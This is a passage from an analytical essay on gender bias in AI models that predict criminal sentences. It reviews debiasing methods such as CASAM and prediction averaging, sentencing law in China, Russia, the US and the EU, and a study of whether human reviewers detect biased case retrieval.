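El Kacemi and colleagues also tried the penalty on 19 gendered pairs, such as "man" and "woman". The average change in the demographic parity gap was −0.001. They present this as a test of conventional debiasing, which uses explicit pairs of gendered words. But the same formula pushes "man" and "woman" further apart, which should make gender easier for the model to detect, if it has any effect. Their result is therefore weak evidence against methods meant to make the two words more alike.

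### CIESAM and CASAM

Chen and colleagues proposed CIESAM and CASAM to make a model concentrate on the legally relevant facts. Both methods begin by using a language tool to extract relation triples, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. From the sentence "The man pushed the victim and took her phone", the tool might extract:

- the man – pushed – the victim
- the man – took – her phone

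A second tool finds expressions that refer to the same person, such as "the man" and a later "he". The method merges similar items, drops new triples that largely repeat earlier ones, and joins the rest into a graph. The graph is meant to keep the events and leave out most of the grammar and repetition.

CIESAM turns the graph back into a sequence of words and feeds it to the model together with the original text:

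input = β × original text + (1 − β) × text from the graph

Here both texts are in numerical form, and β is between 0 and 1.

CASAM changes attention, the mechanism by which a language model decides how much each word should influence the representation of every other word. The model first calculates a score for each pair of words, and these scores form a table *S*. A second table, *A*, has a 1 for each pair that the graph connects and a 0 for every other pair. The new scores are:

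S′ = αS + (1 − α)(S ⊙ A)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two tables entry by entry. The formula leaves the scores of connected pairs unchanged and multiplies all other scores by α. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 100%.

The table shows the F1 scores. In each cell, the first figure counts every decision equally and the second counts every category equally.

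| Task | Legal-BERT | CIESAM | CASAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| European cases, violations found by the court | 72.3 / 66.0 | 73.4 / 67.4 | 73.8 / 68.5 |
| European cases, violations alleged | 80.6 / 75.2 | 81.0 / 76.7 | 81.4 / 76.0 |
| Contract clauses | 88.2 / 81.9 | 88.7 / 83.6 | 88.7 / 83.5 |

Both methods scored higher than Legal-BERT on every task, but the gains are modest. For violations found by the court, CASAM improved on Legal-BERT by 1.5 and 2.5 points, or 2.1% and 3.8%. The paper's text instead gives 3.8% and 4.5%, which Chen and colleagues repeated in 2024. The table has only one score per model, so it doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs. When El Kacemi and colleagues trained Legal-BERT five times on the European cases, the score that counts categories equally had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so chance could account for part of the gain.

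The experiments also do not show that the relation triples caused the improvement. The 2024 version tests CASAM without its new attention mechanism, but this leaves only Legal-BERT, so the scores are identical to Legal-BERT's. A more useful comparison would have kept the mechanism and connected words at random. El Kacemi and colleagues ran a test of this kind by shuffling their pairs of opposites, and the random pairs had much the same effects as the meaningful ones.

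### Does the filter keep irrelevant information out?

One problem with the design of CASAM is the advice on how to set α. Chen and colleagues write that α should be higher when the extraction tool is more accurate. But in their formula, a higher α weakens the filter, and α = 1 removes it, so a more accurate tool would justify a lower α. The advice for CIESAM has the same problem, since a higher β gives more weight to the original text and less to the graph.

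Another problem is that a score of zero still produces some attention, because softmax raises *e* to the power of each score before calculating the shares, and *e*⁰ is 1. The table gives an invented example with the filter at full strength (α = 0).

| Word | Connected in the graph? | Original score | Attention without filter | Attention with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pushed | Yes | 2 | 24.4% | 61.0% |
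| victim | Yes | 1 | 9.0% | 22.5% |
| the | No | 3 | 66.2% | 8.3% |
| of | No | −2 | 0.4% | 8.3% |

The filter greatly reduces the attention to "the", but it increases the attention to "of", which the model had already learned to ignore. In a longer text, the attention left on unconnected words adds up. If there were 100 of them instead of two, they would together receive 91% of the attention. To exclude a word completely, the filter would have to replace that word's score with a very large negative number.

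For gender, the most serious problem is that the extraction tool builds the graph from grammatical relations and doesn't separate legally relevant facts from irrelevant ones. "The man wore a red jacket" produces as good a triple as "the man stabbed the victim". The subject of a triple is often the person who acted, so gender words are among the most likely to be kept. In a robbery case, the filter could remove the commas but keep "he" next to "pushed". In the worked example that Chen and colleagues published in 2024, "she" is one of the items in the graph.

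The robustness tests, in which the researchers masked small parts of the text, do not settle the matter either. The text of the 2022 version states that both methods beat Legal-BERT by at least 14% on the violations found by the court, but the results table does not support this. When the researchers masked a single word, 0.34% of Legal-BERT's predictions changed, compared with 0.25% of CASAM's and 0.46% of CIESAM's. CIESAM was less stable than Legal-BERT under all eight kinds of edit on this task. The 2024 version drops CIESAM and states that CASAM kept over 99% of its predictions on all three tasks, but its table gives 89.7% when single words were masked in contract clauses.

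Chen and colleagues did not test whether either method reduces a model's reliance on gender. CASAM may make a model slightly more accurate and less sensitive to punctuation, but nothing about how it selects words suggests that the model would treat men and women more alike.

### Averaging the male and female predictions

It is also possible to leave the model as it is and correct its output. Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, run a trained model twice for each person, once with each value of the protected attribute, and average the results:

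fair prediction = ½ × (prediction as a man + prediction as a woman)

One correction averages the model's predictions for the male and female versions of a case. If the model predicts 50 months for a male robber and 46 for a female one, both get 48. This doesn't require retraining the model or knowing how it works inside, and it changes nothing when the two predictions already match.

Arévalo and Oliva tested the method on models that take the protected attribute as a separate input. Models for the COMPAS dataset predict whether American defendants will reoffend within two years, but the protected attribute was race. Sex was the protected attribute in the Adult dataset, which is used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The table shows the demographic parity gap and the accuracy before and after averaging.

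| Dataset and model | Gap before / after | Accuracy before / after |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (race), logistic regression | 0.236 / 0.163 | 66.6% / 66.5% |
| COMPAS (race), random forest | 0.183 / 0.134 | 66.2% / 65.5% |
| COMPAS (race), XGBoost | 0.182 / 0.141 | 66.2% / 65.6% |
| Adult (sex), logistic regression | 0.187 / 0.116 | 84.6% / 84.3% |
| Adult (sex), random forest | 0.193 / 0.184 | 84.1% / 84.5% |
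| Adult (sex), XGBoost | 0.185 / 0.165 | 86.9% / 86.8% |

Accuracy hardly changed, but most of each gap remained. Averaging removes only the direct effect of the protected attribute. The other inputs still act as proxies for it. In the Adult data, for example, education and marital status are correlated with sex. Arévalo and Oliva prove that their predictions are independent of the protected attribute only if all the other inputs are too, which is rarely true of real data.

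They also give a limit on the equalised odds gap that depends only on how much the prediction changes when the attribute changes. This limit can't hold in general, because it would be zero for a model that never uses the attribute, and proxies can still give such a model different error rates for different groups.

A model that reads a fact description has no separate input for gender, so someone would have to write a male and a female version of each description and average the two predictions. If the edit covered every gender word, the result would pass the swap test, because both versions would lead to the same average. If it missed a phrase such as "her husband", the averages could differ. Even with a complete edit, proxies such as the type of job would still affect the prediction.

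In the invented robbery data, averaging the gender-aware model's predictions for a man and a woman gives 53.9 months for a case that reads as serious and 40.4 for one that reads as minor. These predictions are on average 2.3 months too long for women and 2.4 months too short for men. They overestimate women's terms by less than the gender-blind model does, but their mean squared error is higher (95.0 compared with 91.0) because the average weights men's and women's patterns equally, although 90% of the cases are men's.

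If judges took six months off women's sentences and the harm were clear, averaging would make the model give men and women the same term, three months shorter than the judges gave men and three months longer than they gave women.

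## Is a prediction that relies on gender legally valid?

Whether a prediction that relies on gender is legally valid depends on who uses it and for what. A Chinese judge cannot lawfully give a robber a longer sentence because he is a man. But a lawyer who is only forecasting the sentence may want to know everything that affects it. The question is harder when a judge sees the forecast before deciding.

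### The argument that it is invalid

Chen and colleagues worry that a model can reach the right answer for reasons the law does not recognise. Applied to gender, that worry becomes an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. A judgment is valid only if it rests on reasons the law recognises.
2. A prediction that relies on the defendant's gender does not rest on such reasons.
3. The prediction is therefore invalid, even if it matches the sentence the court imposed.

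Statutes and case law support the premise about judgments. Article 61 of China's Criminal Law, in China Daily's English text, bases punishment on the facts, nature and circumstances of the crime and the gravity of the harm to society. Article 5 requires punishment to be proportionate to the offence and the offender's liability. American courts have a similar rule. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin wrote in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) that a sentencing judge misapplies the law by relying on clearly irrelevant or improper factors.

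In practice, the rule protects defendants less than it appears to. In Wisconsin, the defendant has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on the improper factor, which is hard if the judge gave other good reasons for the sentence.

In the invented robbery data, gender helps the model estimate how much harm the robber did, and harm is a reason the law recognises. Someone could therefore object to the premise about gender by arguing that the prediction rests on harm and that gender is only evidence of it. Courts also have to draw conclusions from incomplete evidence.

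A prosecutor without a medical report might argue that the victim's injury was probably severe because the robber was a man. To accept this argument, the court would have to treat other men's robberies as proof of what happened in this one. A man who only bruised his victim would then serve extra months for injuries that other men caused.

On a related objection, the Wisconsin court said that a risk score based on group data would raise a due process problem if it decided the sentence, because defendants are entitled to an individualised sentence. Reliance on group data can't be the whole objection, since every statistical prediction relies on other cases. A model that predicts a longer sentence for a robber who used a gun has also learned from other robbers. The difference from gender is that the law itself attaches a higher penalty to using a gun.

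### A forecast is not a judgment

The conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true, because the first premise is about judgments and the conclusion is about predictions. A defence lawyer who tells a client to expect 46 months is predicting what a judge will do. If the local judges are lenient towards women, a forecast that ignores this will be wrong, and a woman who relies on it to decide whether to plead guilty will be worse informed.

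The argument also assumes that the prediction influences the judgment. If a judge treats the 46 months as a guide, other judges' leniency towards women becomes a reason for this judge's sentence too. The new judgment may later enter a training set and make the link between gender and sentence look better supported than it is.

El Kacemi and colleagues write that under Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a model should not give systematically different predictions for legally equivalent cases that differ only in the parties' demographic characteristics. That may be a good standard for a court's software, but it goes further than Article 14, which protects people's enjoyment of their Convention rights and allows a state to treat men and women differently if it can justify doing so.

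Chalkidis and colleagues argue that equality under the law requires legal language technology to be largely unaffected by characteristics such as gender. However, they test whether models are equally accurate across groups, and a model can meet that standard while predicting different prison terms for men and women from the same description of the facts.

### Where the law takes sex into account

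The law does not always treat gender as irrelevant, although the premise about gender also assumes that it does. Article 4 of China's Criminal Law says that everyone who commits a crime "shall be treated equally in the application of the law", but two other articles set special rules for pregnant women.

Article 49, also in China Daily's text, bars the death penalty for a woman who is pregnant at the time of trial. This could matter in an aggravated robbery case, where death is a possible penalty.

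Article 72 concerns probation, which suspends a prison term of up to three years. The crime must be relatively minor, and the offender must have shown repentance, pose no risk of reoffending and be unlikely to harm the local community. A court *may* grant probation to an offender who meets these conditions, and *must* do so if the offender is pregnant, under 18 or at least 75. The minimum sentence for ordinary robbery is three years, so a pregnant robber who receives it could qualify.

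These rules make pregnancy legally relevant, but not gender. If fact descriptions omitted pregnancy, a model predicting probation could use gender as a proxy and raise the predicted chance of probation for every woman, including those who were not pregnant. The rules don't justify predicting shorter terms for women, since probation suspends a term without shortening it.

American federal law is formally stricter. Congress instructed the U.S. Sentencing Commission to make its guidelines entirely neutral as to the offender's sex. That instruction applies to the guidelines, not to each judge's decision, and the guidelines have been only advisory since 2005. Starr found large gender gaps in federal cases even though the guidelines were neutral, and a model trained on the sentences from those cases could learn the gaps.

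### Exempting women from life imprisonment

Russia's Criminal Code bars life imprisonment for all women, not only pregnant women, as well as for people who were under 18 at the time of the crime and men aged 65 or over. Two men serving life sentences complained that this was discrimination. One had committed three murders, and the other's crimes included the attempted murder of police officers.

In *Khamtokhu and Aksenchik v. Russia* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights sets out the test for discrimination complaints. The applicant must show that the state treated him differently from people in a relevantly similar situation. The state must then show that the difference had a legitimate aim and that the means were proportionate to it. To justify a difference based on sex, the state needs "particularly serious reasons", and traditions or general assumptions alone are not enough.

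The court accepted that the men met the first part of the test because they were in the same position as women convicted of comparable crimes and the law treated them differently because of their sex. But it ruled by ten votes to seven that the exemption for women did not violate the Convention.

The majority relied on international rules that protect women from violence in prison and protect pregnancy and motherhood. It also cited Russian government figures, in which women made up 42,511 of 533,024 prisoners (8%) and only 1,802 people were serving life sentences. European states had little common ground on who should be exempt from life imprisonment, so the court left Russia wide discretion.

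This reasoning seems weak. The small number of women in prison does not explain why a woman who commits murder should be exempt, and rules about pregnancy do not explain why the exemption covers women who are not pregnant. The applicants argued that judges could instead consider each offender's circumstances, including family responsibilities. *Caught between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2020) also criticises the decision, analysing it as a case of gender stereotyping.

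Even so, the judgment shows that European human rights law allows some sentencing rules that distinguish between men and women. It gives much less support to a model that does so. Russia's legislature adopted the exemption openly, and the state defended it as a matter of justice and humanity. A model puts weight on gender only to reduce prediction error, without any legislature enacting that weight, and nobody knows how large it is until someone runs a swap test. If a court used such a model and a swap test showed that men got longer terms, the state would have to justify the difference, and the argument that men usually do more harm looks a lot like a general assumption.

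The Strasbourg court also said that it is not, in principle, its job to decide the right length of a sentence. But it accepted that a settled sentencing policy can raise an issue under the Convention if it affects people in a discriminatory way. Routine use of a biased tool might count as such a policy.

### A risk score that used gender

The Wisconsin case is the closest to a ruling on a prediction that uses gender. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending, which rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and imposed sentences of four and seven years, for a total of six years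 in confinement and five under supervision.

Loomis argued that using gender in the scores violated his right to due process. The company that made COMPAS treated its formula as a trade secret, so the two sides could not agree on how it used gender. Loomis believed the formula counted being a man as a risk factor. The state said COMPAS assessed everyone in the same way and then compared each offender with others of the same gender.

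These two uses of gender would have opposite effects. Treating being male as a risk factor raises men's scores. But if men tend to have higher raw scores than women, comparing a man only with other men places him lower on the ten-point scale than comparing him with everyone. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin did not settle which account was right.

The court rejected Loomis's argument anyway. Both sides seemed to agree that men reoffend more often on average, and the court reasoned that a tool that ignored this would misclassify both men and women. It concluded that using gender promoted accuracy, which benefited defendants as well as the justice system. It added that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender when choosing the sentence.

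There are three reasons not to read this as permission to use gender in a sentencing model whenever it improves accuracy.

The Wisconsin court noted that Loomis had not claimed a violation of equal protection, the constitutional rule most directly concerned with unequal treatment, and decided only the due process question. Loomis did cite *Craig v. Boren*, a 1976 case in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that set a higher minimum age for men than for women to buy weak beer. Oklahoma had statistics about young men's drinking, but the Supreme Court refused to let generalities about groups override equal protection.

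The ruling also bars judges from using a COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. This restriction is relevant here because a predicted prison term concerns only the length of a sentence. The court called a risk tool "a poor fit" for setting that length, because a sentence also punishes past conduct. Judges may still consider the score for other decisions, such as whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community, as long as it isn't the deciding factor.

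Finally, accuracy for a risk tool means correctly predicting who will reoffend, but for a legal judgment prediction model it means matching the sentences that judges imposed. If judges take six months off every woman's sentence, a model that uses gender will be more accurate because it copies that unequal treatment. Under the Wisconsin court's reasoning, this gain in accuracy would justify the model's bias, even though the gain comes from the same bias in the data.

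### Direct and indirect discrimination

European Union law prohibits direct and indirect discrimination. Chalkidis and colleagues describe direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably than others in comparable situations on grounds such as sex. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The EU's sex equality directives mostly cover work, social security, and goods and services, so they do not govern robbery sentences, but the two concepts are still useful for classifying what a model does.

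When a description reads as serious, the invented model that uses gender predicts 56.6 months for a man and 51.2 for a woman. If a court followed these predictions, the man could make a straightforward claim of direct discrimination. The state might reply that the two robbers were not in comparable situations, since men whose cases read as serious were more likely to have caused serious harm than women whose cases did. But that reply uses sex to show that the situations differ, and accepting it would make almost any accurate stereotype lawful.

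The model without gender words still receives a type of job that is common among the women and rare among the men. It predicts sentences about two months shorter for robbers with that job. This rule is neutral on its face but mostly disadvantages men, so a challenge to it would be a claim of indirect discrimination. The state would struggle to defend the rule, because the job has nothing to do with the robbery and helps prediction only as a proxy for gender.

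A case outside criminal sentencing shows why gender-neutral wording may not be enough to rule out discrimination. A Council of Europe summary describes a Maltese man who was fined for failing to appear for jury service. Maltese law made men and women equally eligible, but he complained about what he described as a well-established practice. The European Court of Human Rights held that Article 14 applied. Similarly, a court could not defend its software simply by pointing out that the software has no field for gender.

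The gender-blind model can also be accused of indirect discrimination, this time against women. It makes the same prediction for identical descriptions, but it overestimates women's terms by an average of 4.2 months and slightly underestimates men's. The best defence is that treating like cases alike is a legitimate aim. It is harder to show that the model is *necessary*, because clearer records of harm would shrink the overestimate without reintroducing gender as an input.

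Some differences in sentences between men and women should be lawful under either claim. If every description makes the harm clear and the judges are impartial, men still receive 7.2 months more on average. This disadvantages men as a group, but the law bases the penalty on the harm, and a man and a woman who caused the same harm get the same term.

### Who is harmed?

Discussions of the robbery example usually focus on men who get longer sentences because of what other men did. In the invented data, the size of that harm depends heavily on the comparison. The predicted sentence for a man whose case reads as serious is 5.4 months longer than for a woman with the same description, but only about half a month longer than a gender-blind model would predict for him. Men make up 90% of the cases, so the gender-blind model's predictions for everyone are already close to those for men. Adding gender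 mainly shortens the predictions for women, by four or five months.

The men's complaint therefore resembles the one in the Russian case, where women received a benefit that men did not. The lack of a right to that benefit doesn't defeat the complaint, because the European Court of Human Rights counts less favourable treatment as discrimination even when the Convention does not require the better treatment that others receive.

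Deleting gender from the invented model would be an awkward remedy because it would raise women's predicted terms by several months and barely change men's. For women who caused only minor harm, predictions that were already too long on average would become longer still. This is much like levelling down, which means curing discrimination by taking a benefit away from those who have it. In the Russian case, the Equal Rights Trust, a London organisation that intervened, argued that states should not do this.

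Women who caused serious harm would also get longer predicted terms, but theirs would be closer to the sentences courts imposed. If a court followed the model that uses gender, these women would benefit from the stereotype, while their victims might reasonably feel that the court had not taken the injury seriously.

Chalkidis and colleagues are more concerned about models that work less well for some groups, which could widen existing inequalities. The evidence of this harm to women in Chinese criminal cases is weak, because the researchers' own model scored almost the same for both genders.

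Some people think gender should be relevant. To build definitions of fairness from people's judgments, Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2021) asked online participants to compare pairs of hypothetical defendants and choose which deserved more leniency. Participants took gender into account, along with race, age and criminal history. The study was small, and the researchers warn against settling moral questions by crowdsourcing. Its results do not establish what the law permits, especially as participants also took race into account.

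### Rules for AI in courts

The European Union's AI Act classifies as high-risk those systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. That would include a tool that suggests prison terms to judges but not a defence lawyer's forecasting tool, so the Act makes roughly the same distinction between a forecast and a judgment that the validity argument relies on.

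The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to use training data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and to check the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. These duties were to apply to AI systems used in courts from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

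Representative data would help with missing cases, such as minor robberies that prosecutors dropped, but would not remove a link that comes from a real difference in harm. The duty to look for biases is therefore more useful than the duty to use representative data, provided developers test the finished model as well as count the men and women in the data.

China's main document on this is the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, which took effect on 8 December 2022. Under these opinions, AI may not replace a judge's decision, and its output may serve only as a reference. They also call for AI products free of discrimination and prejudice. A general ban on bias leaves it unclear what developers should measure, since a model can pass a calibration test and still fail the swap test.

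The opinions also promote the technology. Cao (2022) reported in *AI assistance to boost efficiency of judicial sector* that the 20 articles set a goal of a competent AI system to support the courts by 2025, and a better regulated and more effective one by 2030.

China has no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *AI Justice Atlas*, although its ordinary rules on criminal procedure and data protection apply.

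### How courts use these tools

The atlas reports nationwide use of AI in Chinese criminal justice, including by police, prosecutors, courts and defence lawyers. One system helps draft written judgments. Training for users is neither mandatory nor systematic, which matters if the safeguard depends on judges understanding the tool's limits.

The courts' leadership wants more of this technology. The Supreme People's Court's *Deng Xiuming addresses SCO chief justices meeting on AI application in judiciary* (2025) reports an April 2025 speech in which the court's vice-president said that Chinese courts were using big data and AI to improve judicial work faster. Some lawyers are more cautious. Li Bin, a senior partner at a Beijing law firm, says in Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026) that judges should review the details of a case themselves and not rely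 solely on AI summaries.

A summary that describes the same push differently for a man and a woman would also bring gender into the judgment, even though drafting and summarising may seem safer than predicting a sentence.

American courts use tools that predict reoffending rather than court decisions. In its 2016 Loomis decision, the Wisconsin court listed Kentucky, Ohio and Pennsylvania among the states whose laws provided for risk assessments at sentencing. Others, such as Idaho and Louisiana, had laws that allowed or required such information in some cases. A tool can also move from one purpose to another. COMPAS, for example, was designed for prison and probation staff, and judges began using it only later.

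### Does human review correct a biased aid?

Rules that leave the decision to a judge assume that the judge will notice and resist a biased suggestion. Ruizhe Zhang, Ai and colleagues (2024; not the group behind *LJPCHECK*) tested an assumption close to this in *Gender Biased Legal Case Retrieval System on Users' Decision Process*. They studied case retrieval, in which a search engine finds earlier judgments similar to the case at hand. Chinese lawyers and judges use it widely. If the results happened to show men with long sentences and women with short ones, a judge might absorb the pattern.

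The researchers recruited 72 law students who specialised in criminal law and asked them to act as judges. Each student sentenced the defendants in three real cases: an intentional injury, an arson and an embezzlement by an employee. The courts had imposed sentences of 12, 36 and 120 months. For each case, the students read six earlier judgments for the same offence, three with lighter sentences and three with heavier ones.

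The original judgments did not reveal the defendants' gender, so the researchers could assign it. In the most biased sets, all three lighter sentences went to one gender and all three heavier ones to the other. In milder sets, the split was two to one, and in neutral sets, the lighter and heavier sentences had the same mix of men and women. The researchers also varied the gender of the defendant whom the participant had to sentence, and kept everything else the same.

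The table shows the average sentences in months that participants gave to male and female defendants.

| Case | After judgments lenient to men: men / women | After neutral judgments: men / women | After judgments harsh to men: men / women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional injury | 12.5 / 11.8 | 12.2 / 13.3 | 11.0 / 12.5 |
| Arson | 36.3 / 37.0 | 42.4 / 37.3 | 40.0 / 39.8 |
| Embezzlement | 128.2 / 117.9 | 122.2 / 117.1 | 116.3 / 119.2 |

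In two of the three cases, participants treated men better relative to women after reading judgments that were harsh to men, which is the opposite of copying the bias. For embezzlement, men received 10 months more than women after judgments that were lenient to men, and 3 months less after judgments that were harsh to them. None of these differences was statistically significant, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that developers of retrieval systems need not worry too much about gender bias in the results.

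That conclusion is too strong. Each of the six groups had only 11 to 13 people, and the sentences varied widely, so the study had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about a quarter of the sentence. It could easily have missed a 10% effect, about the size of the gap in the invented robbery data.

The reported statistics are also inconsistent. Across all participants, regardless of which judgments they had read, the average sentence for the injury was 12.97 months for female defendants and 11.74 for male defendants. The researchers give *p*-values between 0.16 and 0.25 for the three cases, but their averages and standard deviations imply about 0.03 for the injury and about 0.5 for the embezzlement. The injury result is not strong evidence of bias, since with three cases there is about a 9% chance of at least one value that low even if gender has no effect. But the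 claim that no difference was significant needs checking.

In a questionnaire at the end, participants rated how gender-biased the judgments they had read were, on a scale from −2 (not at all) to 2 (strongly). The average was −1.34 for those who had read neutral sets, −0.68 for mildly biased sets and −0.65 for the most biased ones. People who read biased judgments were somewhat more suspicious, but on average they still tended to think there was no gender bias. They were about as likely to report bias by age or region, although the researchers had assigned ages at random and left the regions unchanged.

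This gives little reason to trust human review. The participants could compare six judgments side by side and still could not tell where the bias was. A judge who sees a single predicted term has even less information. If the screen shows 50 months for a male robber, the judge cannot see that the same model would have predicted 46 for a woman.

The study differs from real sentencing in other ways too. The participants were students who had about half an hour for each case and no real defendant in front of them, and none of the cases was a robbery. Experience might make judges harder to influence than students, though a heavy workload might make them easier to influence. A predicted number of months might also influence a judge more than six earlier judgments would, because it is a ready answer with no reasoning to dispute.

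The Wisconsin court tried to help judges by requiring written warnings with every COMPAS report. The warnings cover the secret formula, the use of group data, possible bias against minority offenders, the lack of a validation study for Wisconsin, and that the tool was not designed for sentencing. None of them mentions gender. To let judges correct for gender, a court could show them the predictions for both the male and female versions of the case, or have them write down a provisional sentence before seeing any prediction.
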